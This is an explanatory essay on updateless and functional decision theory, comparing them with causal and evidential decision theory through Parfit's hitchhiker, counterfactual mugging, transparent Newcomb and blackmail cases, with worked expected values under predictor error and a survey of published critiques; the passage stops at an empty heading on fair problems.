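# Acting on Commitments One Never Made, and What Predictor Error Does to the Reasoning

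## What does it mean to ask what a past self would have committed to?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is uncertain what a choice will lead to. In the usual method, the agent looks ahead to each option's possible outcomes, multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability, and adds up the products to get the option's expected value. It then chooses the option with the highest expected value. This method becomes contentious when a predictor is involved. A predictor is an agent or process that forecasts a person's choice and arranges the situation according to the forecast, so part of what matters has already happened by the time the person chooses. Some decision theorists hold that a person in this situation should do whatever an earlier self would have committed to doing, even if the earlier self made no commitment and had never heard of the predictor.

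The standard example is named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. A traveller is dying of thirst in the desert when a driver stops. The driver is selfish and reads faces very well. He will take her to town only if he expects her to pay him from a cash machine there, but he cannot make her pay once they arrive. LessWrong's *Parfit's hitchhiker*, a reference page on the web forum where much of this debate has taken place, casts the psychologist Paul Ekman as the driver and makes the traveller equally selfish. Once she is in town, paying cannot make her any safer, and she would rather keep the money. Yet if she is the sort of person who keeps it, the driver would very likely have seen that in the desert and left her there. A longer entry, *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, points out that the driver need only be fairly good at reading faces, so long as the change in her chance of survival is worth more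 to her than the fare.

In most tellings, the driver asks whether she will pay and she says yes, which is a promise of sorts, although nothing backs it. Suppose instead that he looks at her in silence, decides, and explains his terms only when they reach town. Then she has made no actual commitment, meaning no promise, resolution or binding before the choice. She does have a disposition, a way she will in fact behave at the cash machine, and he reads that disposition. Chris_Leong draws nearly the same distinction in LessWrong's entry on pre-commitment, where "formal" pre-commitment means a visible step such as a public pledge or a deposit, and "effective" pre-commitment means only that, in a deterministic world, a person was always going to act as she does.

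A hypothetical commitment is one that an earlier self never made but would have made if asked. The traveller's earlier self would surely have agreed to pay, since the alternative was death. But nobody asked her, so the driver had no answer to observe. A traveller who pays out of gratitude gets her lift without thinking about earlier selves. Another might accept that she would have committed to paying but still be disposed to keep the money, and she will die in the desert if the driver reads her correctly. So a hypothetical commitment can only help people who are already disposed to work out what they would have committed to and act on it.

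### Looking back, step by step

For someone with that disposition the reasoning runs as follows.

1. Go back to a moment before the telling observation, the one that makes the sacrifice look pointless. For the traveller this observation is her safe arrival in town.
2. List the policies. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each thing the agent might observe. Here the two that matter are "on reaching town, pay" and "on reaching town, keep the money".
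3. Find the prior expected value of each policy: its average payoff, weighted by the probabilities the agent held before the observation. Those earlier probabilities are her prior. By their lights a traveller with the paying policy probably lives and one with the other policy probably dies.
4. Do now whatever the best policy assigns to what you now see. She pays.

Vladimir Nesov, a contributor to LessWrong, gave a purer case in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), where the commitment is entirely hypothetical. A completely honest predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. On tails it asks you for $100. On heads it would have given you $10,000, provided it had predicted that you would hand over the $100 on tails. The coin has landed tails, Omega is asking for the money, and you will never meet it again. Before the toss, the policy of paying had an expected value of 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000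 = $4,950, against $0 for refusing, so the procedure has you pay. Nesov stresses that you could not have bound yourself in advance by, say, contracting to forfeit a larger sum if you refused, because you first heard of the game after the coin landed.

Nesov's case is also harder than the desert. The traveller who pays is alive because she is the kind of person who pays. The person who pays Omega gets nothing in the only world she will ever see, because she would have received the $10,000 only if the coin had fallen the other way. LessWrong's reference page *Counterfactual Mugging* calls cases like the hitchhiker "all-upside" and Nesov's case "mixed-upside". Someone could reasonably accept the procedure for the desert and reject it here.

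Ordinary reasoning differs from the procedure only in that it updates, or revises probabilities in light of what the agent has observed. Before the toss, heads had probability one half. Once the agent sees tails, heads has probability zero, so the $10,000 drops out of the sum and the agent chooses between losing $100 and losing nothing. The updateless agent still ranks the policies using the original probability of one half. According to LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, followers of the two most common decision theories refuse Omega when they face it, though they would have seen the value of agreeing if asked beforehand.

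"Updateless" is a slightly unfortunate word, since it suggests an agent who ignores evidence. A policy can assign quite different actions to different observations, and an updateless agent who sees rain may well take an umbrella. The observation picks out which line of the policy applies. What it does not do is reopen the question of which policy was best. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes this as a calculation the agent could finish before receiving any input. For every possible mapping *f* from inputs to outputs, compute

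EU(*f*) = Σ M(*f*, *E*) · U(*E*),

where *E* ranges over the ways events might go, M(*f*, *E*) is the weight the agent gives to *E* if it implements *f*, and U(*E*) is how good *E* would be. Call the winner *f*\*. When an input X arrives, return *f*\*(X). No further expected values are needed, however surprising X turns out to be.

### Newcomb's problem

The case that divides decision theorists most is older than either of these. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box A, which holds $1,000, and an opaque box B, which holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only box B. A predictor has already forecast the choice, and it put the million in box B only if it forecast that the agent would take only that box. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) assume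 the predictor is right 99% of the time, an error rate (ε) of 0.01.

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule of choosing the act whose causal consequences have the highest expected value. The agent's choice cannot change what is already in box B. If *p* is the probability that the million is there, taking one box is worth *p* × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever *p* is. The causal decision theorist therefore takes both boxes, and usually finds box B empty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* presents the reply of CDT's defenders, that the problem rewards irrationality. It also presents a conciliatory version, on which a rational person might do well to cultivate a disposition to take one box before the prediction is made, even though actually taking one box is irrational.

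Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the act with the highest expected value when the act itself is treated as evidence. If she takes one box, she learns that the predictor probably expected her to. The million is then there with probability 0.99, and the expected value is $990,000. If she takes both, the probability is 0.01 and the expected value is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, so she takes one box.

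Under functional decision theory (FDT), an agent chooses as if she were selecting the output of her decision procedure everywhere it runs, including inside a predictor. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor's model of her to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither affects the other, but if both work, they give the same answer to 6288 + 1048, so it would be odd to imagine one answer changing without the other. Likewise, when an FDT agent imagines taking both boxes, she also imagines a different prediction. Her expected payoff is $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both, so she takes one.

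That is the same act and the same arithmetic as under EDT, but the reasons differ, as a medical case shows. Suppose a lesion causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. On its standard formulation, EDT counsels against smoking because smoking is evidence of the lesion. An FDT agent who enjoys smoking smokes. The lesion contains no model of her reasoning, so she has no reason to suppose it would be absent if she abstained. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a paper in defence of FDT, criticises EDT for treating spurious correlations as relevant to the decision and CDT for treating relevant ones as spurious. However, FDT requires asking what would follow if a fixed procedure gave a different output on a fixed input. That output is a matter of logic, so this means reasoning from an impossibility, and Yudkowsky and Soares concede that they have no satisfactory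 account of how to do it.

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is the family of theories that rank policies by prior expected value. In the standard Newcomb's problem, the agent learns nothing before choosing, so her only policies are "take one" and "take both". UDT also recommends one-boxing here, as long as the version used lets the forecast vary with the policy. The theory adds something new when box B is transparent as well. The agent then sees what is in both boxes before choosing, and two possible observations and two possible acts give her four policies. Suppose the predictor fills box B only if it forecasts that she would leave box A behind on seeing both boxes full, and that it still errs one time in a hundred.

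| Policy | Chance that box B is full | Prior expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box whatever you see | 0.99 | $990,000 |
| Take one if B is full, both if it is empty | 0.99 | $990,010 |
| Take both if B is full, one if it is empty | 0.01 | $10,010 |
| Take both whatever you see | 0.01 | $11,000 |

The second row is better by ten dollars. An agent who follows it leaves the thousand dollars in box A even when she sees a million in box B. Under both CDT and EDT, she would take the thousand. Once she has seen the million, her choice is no longer evidence about whether it is there, so EDT's reason for one-boxing no longer applies.

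### Two questions that come apart

The transparent boxes show that a theory of choice has to answer two independent questions. The first is which connections between choice and world should count: only causal ones, as in CDT, evidential ones too, as in EDT, or the logical kind that FDT relies on. The second is whether the agent should update on what she sees before she ranks her options.

Christopher Meacham, a philosopher, had already built such combinations before FDT had a name. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, defines a rule he calls cohesive decision theory: perform the act that you would have bound yourself to perform, had you been able to bind yourself. In his notation each complete strategy CS gets the score

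CoEU(CS) = Σ ic(*w* : CS) · iu(*w*),

where *w* ranges over possible worlds, iu is the agent's initial utilities, and ic is her initial degrees of belief (whose beliefs those should be is a question he leaves partly open). The colon is a placeholder. Put ordinary conditional probability in its place and the theory is evidential; put a causal notion there and it is causal. Either way the theory is updateless, because the beliefs that score the strategies are the initial ones.

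The table below shows how the combinations differ, assuming the imagined binding happens at the start of the agent's life. The last column uses a variant of Meacham's case in which the predictor made its forecast before the agent was born.

| | Opaque box, forecast during her life | Transparent box, B full, forecast during her life | Opaque box, forecast before her birth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal, updates (CDT) | both | both | both |
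| Evidential, updates (EDT) | one | both | one |
| Causal, updateless | one | one | both |
| Evidential, updateless | one | one | one |

As the third row shows, a causal theorist can be updateless and leave the thousand dollars behind, because binding herself early in life would have caused the predictor to fill the box. If the forecast was made before her birth, no act of hers could have caused that, so she takes both boxes. She is updateless but still counts only causal connections. Much of the argument about FDT confuses the question of whether to update with the question of which connections count. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, a forum post, separates them by treating the choice between CDT and EDT as decision theory proper and the choice about updating as part of a separate subject, "commitment theory".

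### Where the idea came from

Philosophers had long defended sticking to a plan after the reasons for it have lapsed. Edward McClennen (1990) argued for "resolute choice", the view that it is rational to carry out a plan even when a later step has become locally harmful, and David Gauthier (1994) defended a related view. As Meacham reads them, both accounts concern an agent who actually made a plan or commitment earlier.

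Within a few months of Eliezer Yudkowsky starting LessWrong in February 2009, writers there had extended the reasoning to commitments nobody made. The *Timeline of decision theory* dates Nesov's post to 19 March of that year and Wei Dai's reply to the wider puzzle to 13 August. *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai, 2009) asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, which receives an input and must choose an output. The algorithm considers every program it cares about that runs a copy of it on that input, and picks the output that gives the best results across those programs. It never sets the probability of an unobserved branch to zero. This became UDT, although McAllister's formula, which ranks whole mappings from inputs to outputs at once, reflects a later fix. Dai's treatment of Nesov's case already allows for a fallible predictor. The algorithm must examine the predictor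 to judge its accuracy, and it pays only if paying makes the predictor sufficiently more likely to forecast payment.

Meacham reached much the same view from the academic literature. In 2004, Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne published a puzzle in which Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, worth 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on to Eve, and offers them to her one by one. If she accepts infinitely many, she is expelled from Eden and loses 10 units of value. Each piece is worth taking whatever she does about the others, so she takes them all and ends at −9. If she had been able to bind herself to a finite number, she could have stayed in Eden and had most of the apple. They concluded that nothing was wrong with standard decision theory and that Eve merely lacked a useful ability. Meacham replied that this shows only that she would have been fine in a different situation, while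 some rules, including cohesive decision theory, spare her in the situation she is in. He notes that cohesive decision theory requires no willpower, foresight or earlier act of commitment, and in this he differs from Gauthier and McClennen.

Yudkowsky and Soares combined these lines of work in 2017, crediting Dai, Meacham and Gauthier among others. FDT agents, they write, "simply act as they would have ideally precommitted to act". Their formal version ranks single actions, but they say in a footnote that they prefer a version that ranks policies, which makes it very close to UDT. In 2019, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant gave the shortest statement of UDT: do "whatever your earlier self would have committed to do".

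The wording obscures the fact that the earlier self committed to nothing. The traveller who walks away from the cash machine without paying breaks no promise and abandons no resolution, and it is not obvious why a calculation she could have done in the desert but didn't should bind her in town. The predictor can also be wrong. Its mistakes have a weight of only ε, which may be tiny, in the prior expected value of a policy. But an agent who follows the best policy may find herself in a situation that only a mistake could have produced. In the case critics press hardest, she sees a live bomb in the box her policy tells her to take. She then faces only that outcome, although it barely affected the calculation made before the prediction.

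## How is a commitment that was never made given an expected value?

When a predictor is involved, a policy's prior expected value must account for the predictor's mistakes as well as its successes. To calculate it, one multiplies the probability of each possible forecast, given that the agent has that policy, by the payoff that follows, and adds the results. If there is also a chance event, such as a coin toss, its probability is another factor in each product. The sum is the same whether or not anyone ever made a commitment.

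### The hitchhiker

Let the traveller's life be worth L to her, let the fare be c, and count dying as zero. Suppose for now that the driver misreads both kinds of traveller with the same probability, ε.

If her policy is to pay, he reads her correctly with probability 1 − ε, and she ends up alive and short of the fare. Otherwise he leaves her in the desert. So

EV(pay) = (1 − ε)(L − c) + ε × 0 = (1 − ε)(L − c).

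If her policy is to refuse, she survives only when he mistakes her for a payer, and then she keeps the money as well:

EV(refuse) = (1 − ε) × 0 + ε × L = εL.

Paying wins when (1 − ε)(L − c) > εL. Multiplying out and collecting the ε terms gives L − c > ε(2L − c), so the condition is

ε < (L − c)/(2L − c).

Yudkowsky and Soares value survival (L) at $1,000,000 and set the payment (c) at $1,000, with a driver who detects lies with 99% accuracy. Paying is then worth 0.99 × $999,000 = $989,010, and refusing is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000. Paying has the higher expected value as long as the driver's error rate is below 999,000/1,999,000, or about 0.49975, so the driver only has to be slightly better than chance.

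A construction from Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, helps to explain how such an inaccurate predictor could justify paying. They take the opaque-box version of Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right only 75% of the time, which makes one-boxing worth $750,000 and two-boxing $251,000. We can picture this predictor as tossing a coin. On tails it simulates the agent and goes by the result, and on heads it fills the box at random. It is always right on tails and right half the time on heads, which comes to 75%.

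By the same construction, a driver with error rate ε is equivalent to one who reads the traveller with probability 1 − 2ε and guesses otherwise. At ε = ½ he only guesses, so being willing to pay gains her nothing. At the threshold he reads her about once in 2,000 encounters. This is enough because her life is worth a thousand times the fare and she pays only if she gets the lift.

The closer the fare comes in value to her life, the more accurate the predictor has to be. If the fare is worth half as much to her as her life, the error threshold falls to one third, and at nine tenths it falls to about 0.09. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) calls it a common misconception that these problems need a perfect predictor, and gives the example of a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent who makes the same choice as you 90% of the time. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate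 and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. With error rate ε, cooperating is worth 2(1 − ε) and defecting is worth (1 − ε) + 3ε, so at 90% accuracy the values are 1.8 and 1.2. Cooperating is worth more only if ε is below one quarter.

A single ε can also mislead, because the driver may leave a payer behind (with probability *a*) or give a refuser a lift (with probability *b*), and these probabilities can differ. Paying has the higher expected value when (1 − *a*)(L − c) > *b*L. If a driver picks up everybody and 99 in 100 travellers pay, he is correct 99% of the time, but *a* is 0 and *b* is 1, so refusing is worth $1,000,000 and paying $999,000. We therefore need the chance of a mistake given the policy being evaluated, which we can't get from a good track record by itself.

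The forecast has to depend on the policy. Cooper and colleagues write this as a "dependence function", which takes the agent's policy and returns the behaviour of whatever else in the world varies with it. If the driver picks up everybody, the function is constant, and the agent who pays loses money and gains nothing. Causal and evidential theories have long disagreed about what counts as dependence, and Cooper and colleagues adopt an evidential standard.

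### Two transparent boxes

In the transparent-box problem, the predictor fills box B only if it forecasts that the agent will leave the $1,000 in box A behind on seeing the million. If she sees that B is empty, she may as well take both, so assume that she does. Then

EV(one-box on seeing the million) = (1 − ε) × $1,000,000 + ε × $1,000,

EV(two-box on seeing the million) = ε × $1,001,000 + (1 − ε) × $1,000.

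At ε = 0.01, these expected values are the $990,010 and $11,000 found earlier. One-boxing has the higher expected value when 999,000 > 1,999,000ε, or when ε is below 0.49975, the same threshold as in the hitchhiker case.

This is not a coincidence, because subtracting $1,000 from every payoff leaves the agent with $999,000 if she leaves A beside a full box, $1,000,000 if she takes both, and nothing if B is empty. These are the traveller's payoffs for paying, refusing and dying. Yudkowsky and Soares call the two problems precisely equivalent and wonder why some philosophers would pay the driver but take both boxes. They suspect that the framing is responsible, because death in the desert is a vivid image and keeping the fare feels like betraying someone who saved your life. The arithmetic supports them if the traveller is purely selfish. But a traveller who pays out of gratitude values something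 these payoffs leave out, so her verdicts on the two problems need not match.

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) gives the same totals, although its printed working for the second sums to $10,990 because it credits the lucky two-boxer with $1,000,000 instead of $1,001,000. The paper also briefly explains what an updateless agent does differently.

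A causal graph has a node for each variable and arrows from causes to effects. Here the variables are the prediction P, the decision D and the payoff U, with an arrow from P to D because the agent sees the boxes before she chooses. A "mechanised" graph adds a second node for each variable, representing the mechanism that determines how the variable responds to its inputs. The decision's mechanism is the agent's decision rule R, which is her policy when the problem has only one decision. The prediction's mechanism depends on R, since the predictor responds to what sort of agent she is.

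An agent who follows CDT ranks acts by

E[U | do(D = d), Obs = o].

The "do" means setting the decision to *d* from outside and leaving everything upstream of it as it was, and "Obs = o" means that she has updated on what she saw. She saw the million, so P is fixed and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more. EDT drops the "do" and treats D = d as evidence, which makes no difference once she has observed P. The updateless agent ranks rules by

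E[U | do(R = r)].

The calculation now intervenes on the rule R instead of the act, and it no longer conditions on the observation. Setting R to "take both on seeing the million" now changes the prediction too, so the million is probably never put there.

MacDermott and colleagues stress that both changes are necessary. If the agent chooses a rule but still conditions on the box being full, the prediction stays fixed and she takes both boxes.

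### Counterfactual mugging

In Nesov's coin-toss case, the policy of paying Omega $100 on tails was worth $4,950 with a perfect predictor. Now let Omega be wrong with probability ε, so that on heads it sometimes withholds the $10,000 from a payer and sometimes gives it to a refuser:

EV(pay) = ½ × (−$100) + ½ × (1 − ε) × $10,000 = $4,950 − $5,000ε,

EV(refuse) = ½ × $0 + ½ × ε × $10,000 = $5,000ε.

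Paying wins while $4,950 > $10,000ε, that is, while ε is below 0.495.

| Case | Cooperating, at ε = 0.01 | Not cooperating, at ε = 0.01 | Cooperating wins while ε is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitchhiker (pay or refuse) | $989,010 | $10,000 | 0.49975 |
| Transparent boxes (one or both, on seeing the million) | $990,010 | $11,000 | 0.49975 |
| Counterfactual mugging (pay or refuse, on tails) | $4,900 | $50 | 0.495 |

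The structure of Omega's rather contrived coin flip also turns up in ordinary bluffing. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes an equivalent card game. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it. Bob, who knows how she plays, then states his probability *p* that the card is high, and she loses *p*² dollars. If she shows only her low cards, she loses nothing on those, but Bob knows that a hidden card is high, so he says 1 and she loses a dollar. Her average loss is 50¢. If she never shows a card, Bob always says ½ and she loses 25¢. So Alice does best on average if she hides her low cards, even though showing one would save her 25¢ for certain, because hiding them cuts her loss on high cards from a dollar to 25¢. According to LessWrong's reference page on the mugging, Scott Garrabrant, who devised the game, prefers it because the player creates the awkward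 situation herself to keep a secret, whereas Omega seems to be playing a trick.

The mugging also needs a separate probability for heads, whereas the hitchhiker's chance of reaching town follows from her policy and the driver's error rate. By the time the question comes up, the coin has already landed tails. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability*, a reply to Nesov, discusses where the one half comes from. You may never have thought this toss had an even chance of heads, so the one half is a reconstruction of what you would have thought.

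The verdict can survive a good deal of disagreement about that number. If the prior probability of heads is *h*, paying is worth *h*(1 − ε) × $10,000 − (1 − *h*) × $100 and refusing *h*ε × $10,000. At ε = 0.01, paying wins as long as *h* is above 1/99, or about 1%. Still, someone whose earlier self was 99.5% sure of tails should refuse by this method, even though she faces the same request and sees the same coin. (Coins whose result was already settled raise a harder problem about whose ignorance counts, which comes up later.)

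Which branches to include is also an assumption. A commenter under Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* invented "No-mega", an equally honest being that pays $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Suppose that both predict perfectly, and that your prior probability is *p* of meeting No-mega and 1 − *p* of meeting Omega. Paying Omega is worth $4,950(1 − *p*) and refusing is worth $10,000*p*, so refusing is better once *p* exceeds about 0.33. Another commenter replies that once Omega is standing in front of you, Omega certainly exists and No-mega almost certainly does not. But as someone in the thread objects, that reply uses Omega's appearance to revise the probabilities, which an updateless agent is not supposed to do. Such an agent can ignore No-mega only if her prior already made Omega more likely than No-mega. This is one reason to take seriously the restriction in *Embedded Agency*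 that UDT makes sense only if the earlier self could foresee every situation that might arise.

### Who gets the money

The three thresholds are nearly the same, but the benefits go to different people. Suppose ε is 0.01. Of 1,000 travellers who would pay, about 990 reach town and hand over $1,000 each. Of 1,000 who would refuse, about ten reach town and the other 990 die. A causal decision theorist will point out that each refuser who reaches town is $1,000 better off than the payers there.

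Now take 1,000 people who would pay Omega. About 500 see tails and lose $100 each. Of the 500 who see heads, 495 receive $10,000. The average gain is $4,900, which matches the formula, but the people who paid receive none of the winnings. Imagining a crowd also makes the policy look better than it does in the original problem. Nesov stipulates a single toss and a single meeting, so when someone pays, no one else is receiving the $10,000.

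*Two Types of Updatelessness*, a short LessWrong post, introduced the distinction between all-upside and mixed-upside cases. In mixed-upside cases the gain goes to other possible selves that the agent no longer believes are real, and the post concludes that any claim of higher expected value there depends entirely on one's prior. A commenter replied that the gains go to other possible selves in both kinds of case, and that the cases differ in whether the person choosing would be there whatever she chose. The post's author agreed. This test separates the traveller's case from that of Omega's victim, because the traveller would probably not be in town if she were disposed to refuse, while Omega asks for the $100 whatever the victim is disposed to do.

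In the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma, a variant of the mugging described on LessWrong, Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, and then pays $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid on the other result. With a perfect predictor, someone who always pays gains $9,900 on either result, and someone who always refuses gets nothing. If the predictor errs with probability ε, paying has an expected value of $10,000(1 − ε) − $100 and refusing has an expected value of $10,000ε, so paying is better while ε is below 0.495. The original mugging has the same threshold, so the threshold doesn't depend on whether the payer profits on both results.

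Supporters offer this variant as evidence that a good decision has to take account of branches that did not happen. The variant is a problem for an agent who updates. On tails she sees that paying $100 will earn her nothing, since Omega's payment depends on what she would have done on heads. She reasons the same way on heads, so she is certain to miss out on $9,900. But I doubt that this settles the original case. An agent who is ready to pay on either result in the variant gains in the branch she is actually in, whereas no disposition in the original brings money to someone who has seen tails. The $4,900 may be calculated correctly and still give that person no reason to pay.

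### What exactly the predictor forecasts

The transparent-box problem specifies that the predictor forecasts what the agent will do on seeing the million. Some versions say only that it forecasts whether she will take one box. Suppose the agent takes both boxes if B is full and only B if it is empty. If the predictor forecasts one box, it fills B and she takes both. If it forecasts two, it leaves B empty and she takes one. The prediction is always wrong, so the problem cannot also stipulate an error rate of 1%. The graph would also contain a loop, because the decision would depend on a prediction that depends on the decision. Meacham avoids this by barring such policies. MacDermott and colleagues instead let the forecast depend on the agent's rule, which includes predicting her response to one particular observation as a special case.

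The best policy depends on which observation the predictor's forecast is about. Suppose the predictor fills B only if it forecasts that she would leave A behind on seeing B *empty*, and keep ε at 0.01. Taking only B whatever she sees is worth $990,000, and taking both boxes whatever she sees is worth $11,000. The best policy is now to take only B if it is empty and both boxes if it is full, which is worth 0.99 × $1,001,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,990. An updateless agent who sees the million therefore takes the thousand as well, whereas before she left it behind.

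This last variant also changes when the agent makes her sacrifice. The traveller pays the fare, and the agent in the usual transparent-box problem gives up the $1,000, only if the prediction was correct. In the mugging, Omega collects the $100 whatever it predicted. In this last variant, the agent gives up money only if the predictor has misread her. She finds an empty box where there should have been a million, leaves the $1,000 in the other box, and walks away with nothing. Before the prediction, that possibility lowered the expected value of her policy by only $10. The bomb case has the same structure, except that the misread agent must give up her life.

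## Why might someone honour a commitment they never made?

An agent who finds box B empty and still leaves $1,000 behind in box A needs a good reason. Her policy had the highest expected value before she looked, but following it now leaves her with nothing. Supporters of updateless choice give four arguments for following it anyway: if they could, agents who update would bind themselves in advance and would rewrite themselves, they would sometimes pay to stay ignorant, and they usually end up poorer.

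### Binding oneself in advance

Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmail case with the same structure as the empty box. A blackmailer has information that would cost both her and her victim $1,000,000 if it came out. She has written a program that, once started, will publish the information unless the victim pays her $1,000. She predicts the victim perfectly and runs the program only if she forecasts that the victim will pay. People who follow CDT or EDT pay, because once the blackmail letter arrives they can lose either $1,000 or $1,000,000. She can therefore blackmail them without risking her own $1,000,000. Followers of either theory would gladly have paid to bind themselves to refuse before she made her forecast.

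An FDT agent refuses without having bound herself, so the letter never comes. Now suppose the blackmailer mistakes a refuser for a payer with probability 0.0009. Refusing then costs 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900 on average, against $1,000 for paying, and the FDT agent still refuses. She does so even with the letter in her hand, knowing that the blackmailer has misread her and that she is about to lose the million. Once the error rate rises above 0.001, she pays. (Yudkowsky and Soares give 0.011% as a rate at which she would pay, which must be a slip for 0.11%.)

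The argument from precommitment is that agents who update can see the value of being committed, but can only get it if they have a warning, a means of binding themselves and often some money to spend. Resolving in advance also requires a warning. Greene (2018) points out in *Success-First Decision Theories* that McClennen's resolute chooser takes both boxes if she first hears of the predictor when she is standing in front of them. She would need no warning if she followed a theory on which she should act as she would have resolved to act.

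CDT agents want to bind themselves in only some of the cases that look like Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine offering one of them two binding commitments, the first to take one box and the second to give up smoking in the lesion case. She would eagerly accept the first, because it causes the predictor to fill the box, and reject the second, because it has no effect on the lesion. So by CDT's own standards, she wants to be bound in the cases that involve a predictor and not in the others.

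A causal decision theorist can accept all this and still deny the conclusion. Committing early enough changes what the predictor does, but acting later as if one had committed does not. A general may wish he had burned the bridge behind his army without thinking that his soldiers should now act as though it were gone. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, published his objections on his blog in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). He imagines someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once, and who will never be in a similar situation again. He thinks it would be insane not to pay. She probably wouldn't have been blackmailed if she were the type to refuse, but he considers this irrelevant because she can no longer choose not to be blackmailed. He admits, though, that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

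Gauthier, whose early work inspired some of this reasoning, later retreated to an intermediate position. On Greene's account, he held that a person should carry out a plan only if doing so leaves her better off than if she had never committed to it. The traveller who has reached town passes this test, since without the disposition to pay she would probably be dead. The victim holding the blackmail letter fails it, because refusing now leaves her far worse off than if she had been disposed to pay.

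### Paying not to look

An agent who follows EDT can't always ignore free information, so it can harm her when it would normally be harmless. Suppose box B is closed, the predictor's error rate is 0.01, and the agent may look inside before choosing. The predictor puts a million dollars in box B if it forecasts that she will take only that box or, if she looks, that she would take only that box on seeing the million. If she doesn't look, she takes one box and expects $990,000. If she looks, she will take both boxes whatever she sees, and the predictor has probably predicted this, so she expects $11,000. She should therefore be willing to pay up to $979,000 to avoid seeing inside.

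Looking is worth $10 to an updateless agent, because it lets her take box A as well when the predictor has wrongly left box B empty. Yudkowsky and Soares say one advantage of FDT is that its followers never pay to avoid information.

The blindfold doesn't help a CDT agent, who takes both boxes with or without it. But in the blackmail case, she too would pay to remain ignorant. If someone warned her before the forecast, she would buy a filter that deletes the letter unread, because the blackmailer runs the program only if the blackmailer expects her to pay.

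Neither agent is obviously irrational. Each is harmed because someone else predicts how she will use information, and people often have good reason not to know things when others can anticipate their response. The principle that free information can't hurt also assumes that looking doesn't change the odds, but the EDT agent's decision to look is itself evidence that the box is empty. Still, it seems odd that she would pay a fortune to avoid looking when she could look and take one box anyway, an option her theory rules out. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the arguments from precommitment and information get their force from a more basic argument about utility. They would endorse precommitting or avoiding information if that really were the way to get more utility.

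### Who ends up richer

In the transparent-box problem, people who would leave the $1,000 behind usually end up far richer than people who would take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that learning your beloved daughter follows FDT would be great news. They think it would be strange if you had to hide textbooks on the correct theory of rationality from her for her own good.

Schwarz replies that who does better depends on which agents are compared. If two people both see a million dollars in box B, the one who takes both boxes leaves with $1,000 more than the other. If two people have both received the blackmail letter, the one who pays ends up $999,000 better off. FDT agents do better overall because they receive the letter less often and find the box full more often. Schwarz agrees that this matters to an engineer who wants to build an agent that does well over its lifetime, and he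 concedes that purely selfish agents in a world like ours might do better with FDT. But he does not accept that this makes their individual acts rational. In a later comment he proposes judging a theory by how well it does across a wide range of decision problems, however the agent came to face them. Selfish CDT agents generally win on that test, though he says he cannot prove that it is the better one.

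Greene treats the disagreement as one about experimental design, specifically which independent variable to change. In Newcomb's problem, we could vary the act while holding fixed everything it doesn't cause, including the contents of the opaque box. Taking both boxes then always yields $1,000 more. Or we could vary the decision theory the agent follows, starting from the point at which she could adopt it. The prediction then varies too, and theories that recommend taking one box do far better. Greene prefers the second experiment because, if people have the same goals, abilities, beliefs and luck, it would be odd for someone to do worse because they are rational.

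This helps locate the dispute, but someone who doesn't find it odd can run the first experiment and get an equally sound result. Greene's preferred experiment also has a limit. He says that if the predictor made its forecast before the agent was born, the experiment would test whatever produced the agent and not her decision-making.

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill objects that Yudkowsky and Soares never settle on what "more utility" means. He quotes passages in which they variously mean what FDT agents get, the average over many repetitions of one problem, an expected value calculated at some unspecified time, what theories tend to achieve in practice, success in "fair" problems only, and what an agent would have got in worlds other than her own. He thinks they are most often asking which theory would give an agent the most utility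 over her life if she used it to make decisions.

On that reading they are looking for a good decision procedure, whereas philosophers propose CDT and EDT as accounts of which acts are right. The two can differ. In chess, a player wins by checkmate but plays better by following rules of thumb, such as not bringing the queen out too early. The best procedure for a human would also be a set of rough heuristics, since nobody can do the calculations that CDT, EDT or FDT requires at every moment. MacAskill says that his hopes for the daughter would depend on the facts. If long-dead predictors had filled the boxes, and he could see inside but she couldn't, he would hope that she followed CDT and took both.

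Demski offered a more precise definition in a comment on MacAskill's draft and defended it in the comments under the published version. He takes "UDT gets the most utility" to mean that it gets the highest expected value according to its own prior. MacAskill's counterexample is that you used to think you preferred avocado to hummus in a sandwich, but you have now tasted both and prefer hummus, so you shouldn't order avocado because of your prior. Demski correctly answers that the policy "order whichever you turn out to like" beats "order avocado" according to that same prior.

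Demski also suggests that anyone describing a decision problem should specify a way of reliably getting agents into it, and that we should judge a theory by how its followers do in the whole arrangement. A description that begins with a full box leaves out how it came to be full. Under this rule, the claim that UDT gets the most utility is clear, and it is true for a single agent whose possible observations and moves are all laid out in advance. But the rule does not explain why someone who knows that the box is full should care about the whole arrangement, and MacAskill finds the prior an unpersuasive standard.

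### Which problems are fair?

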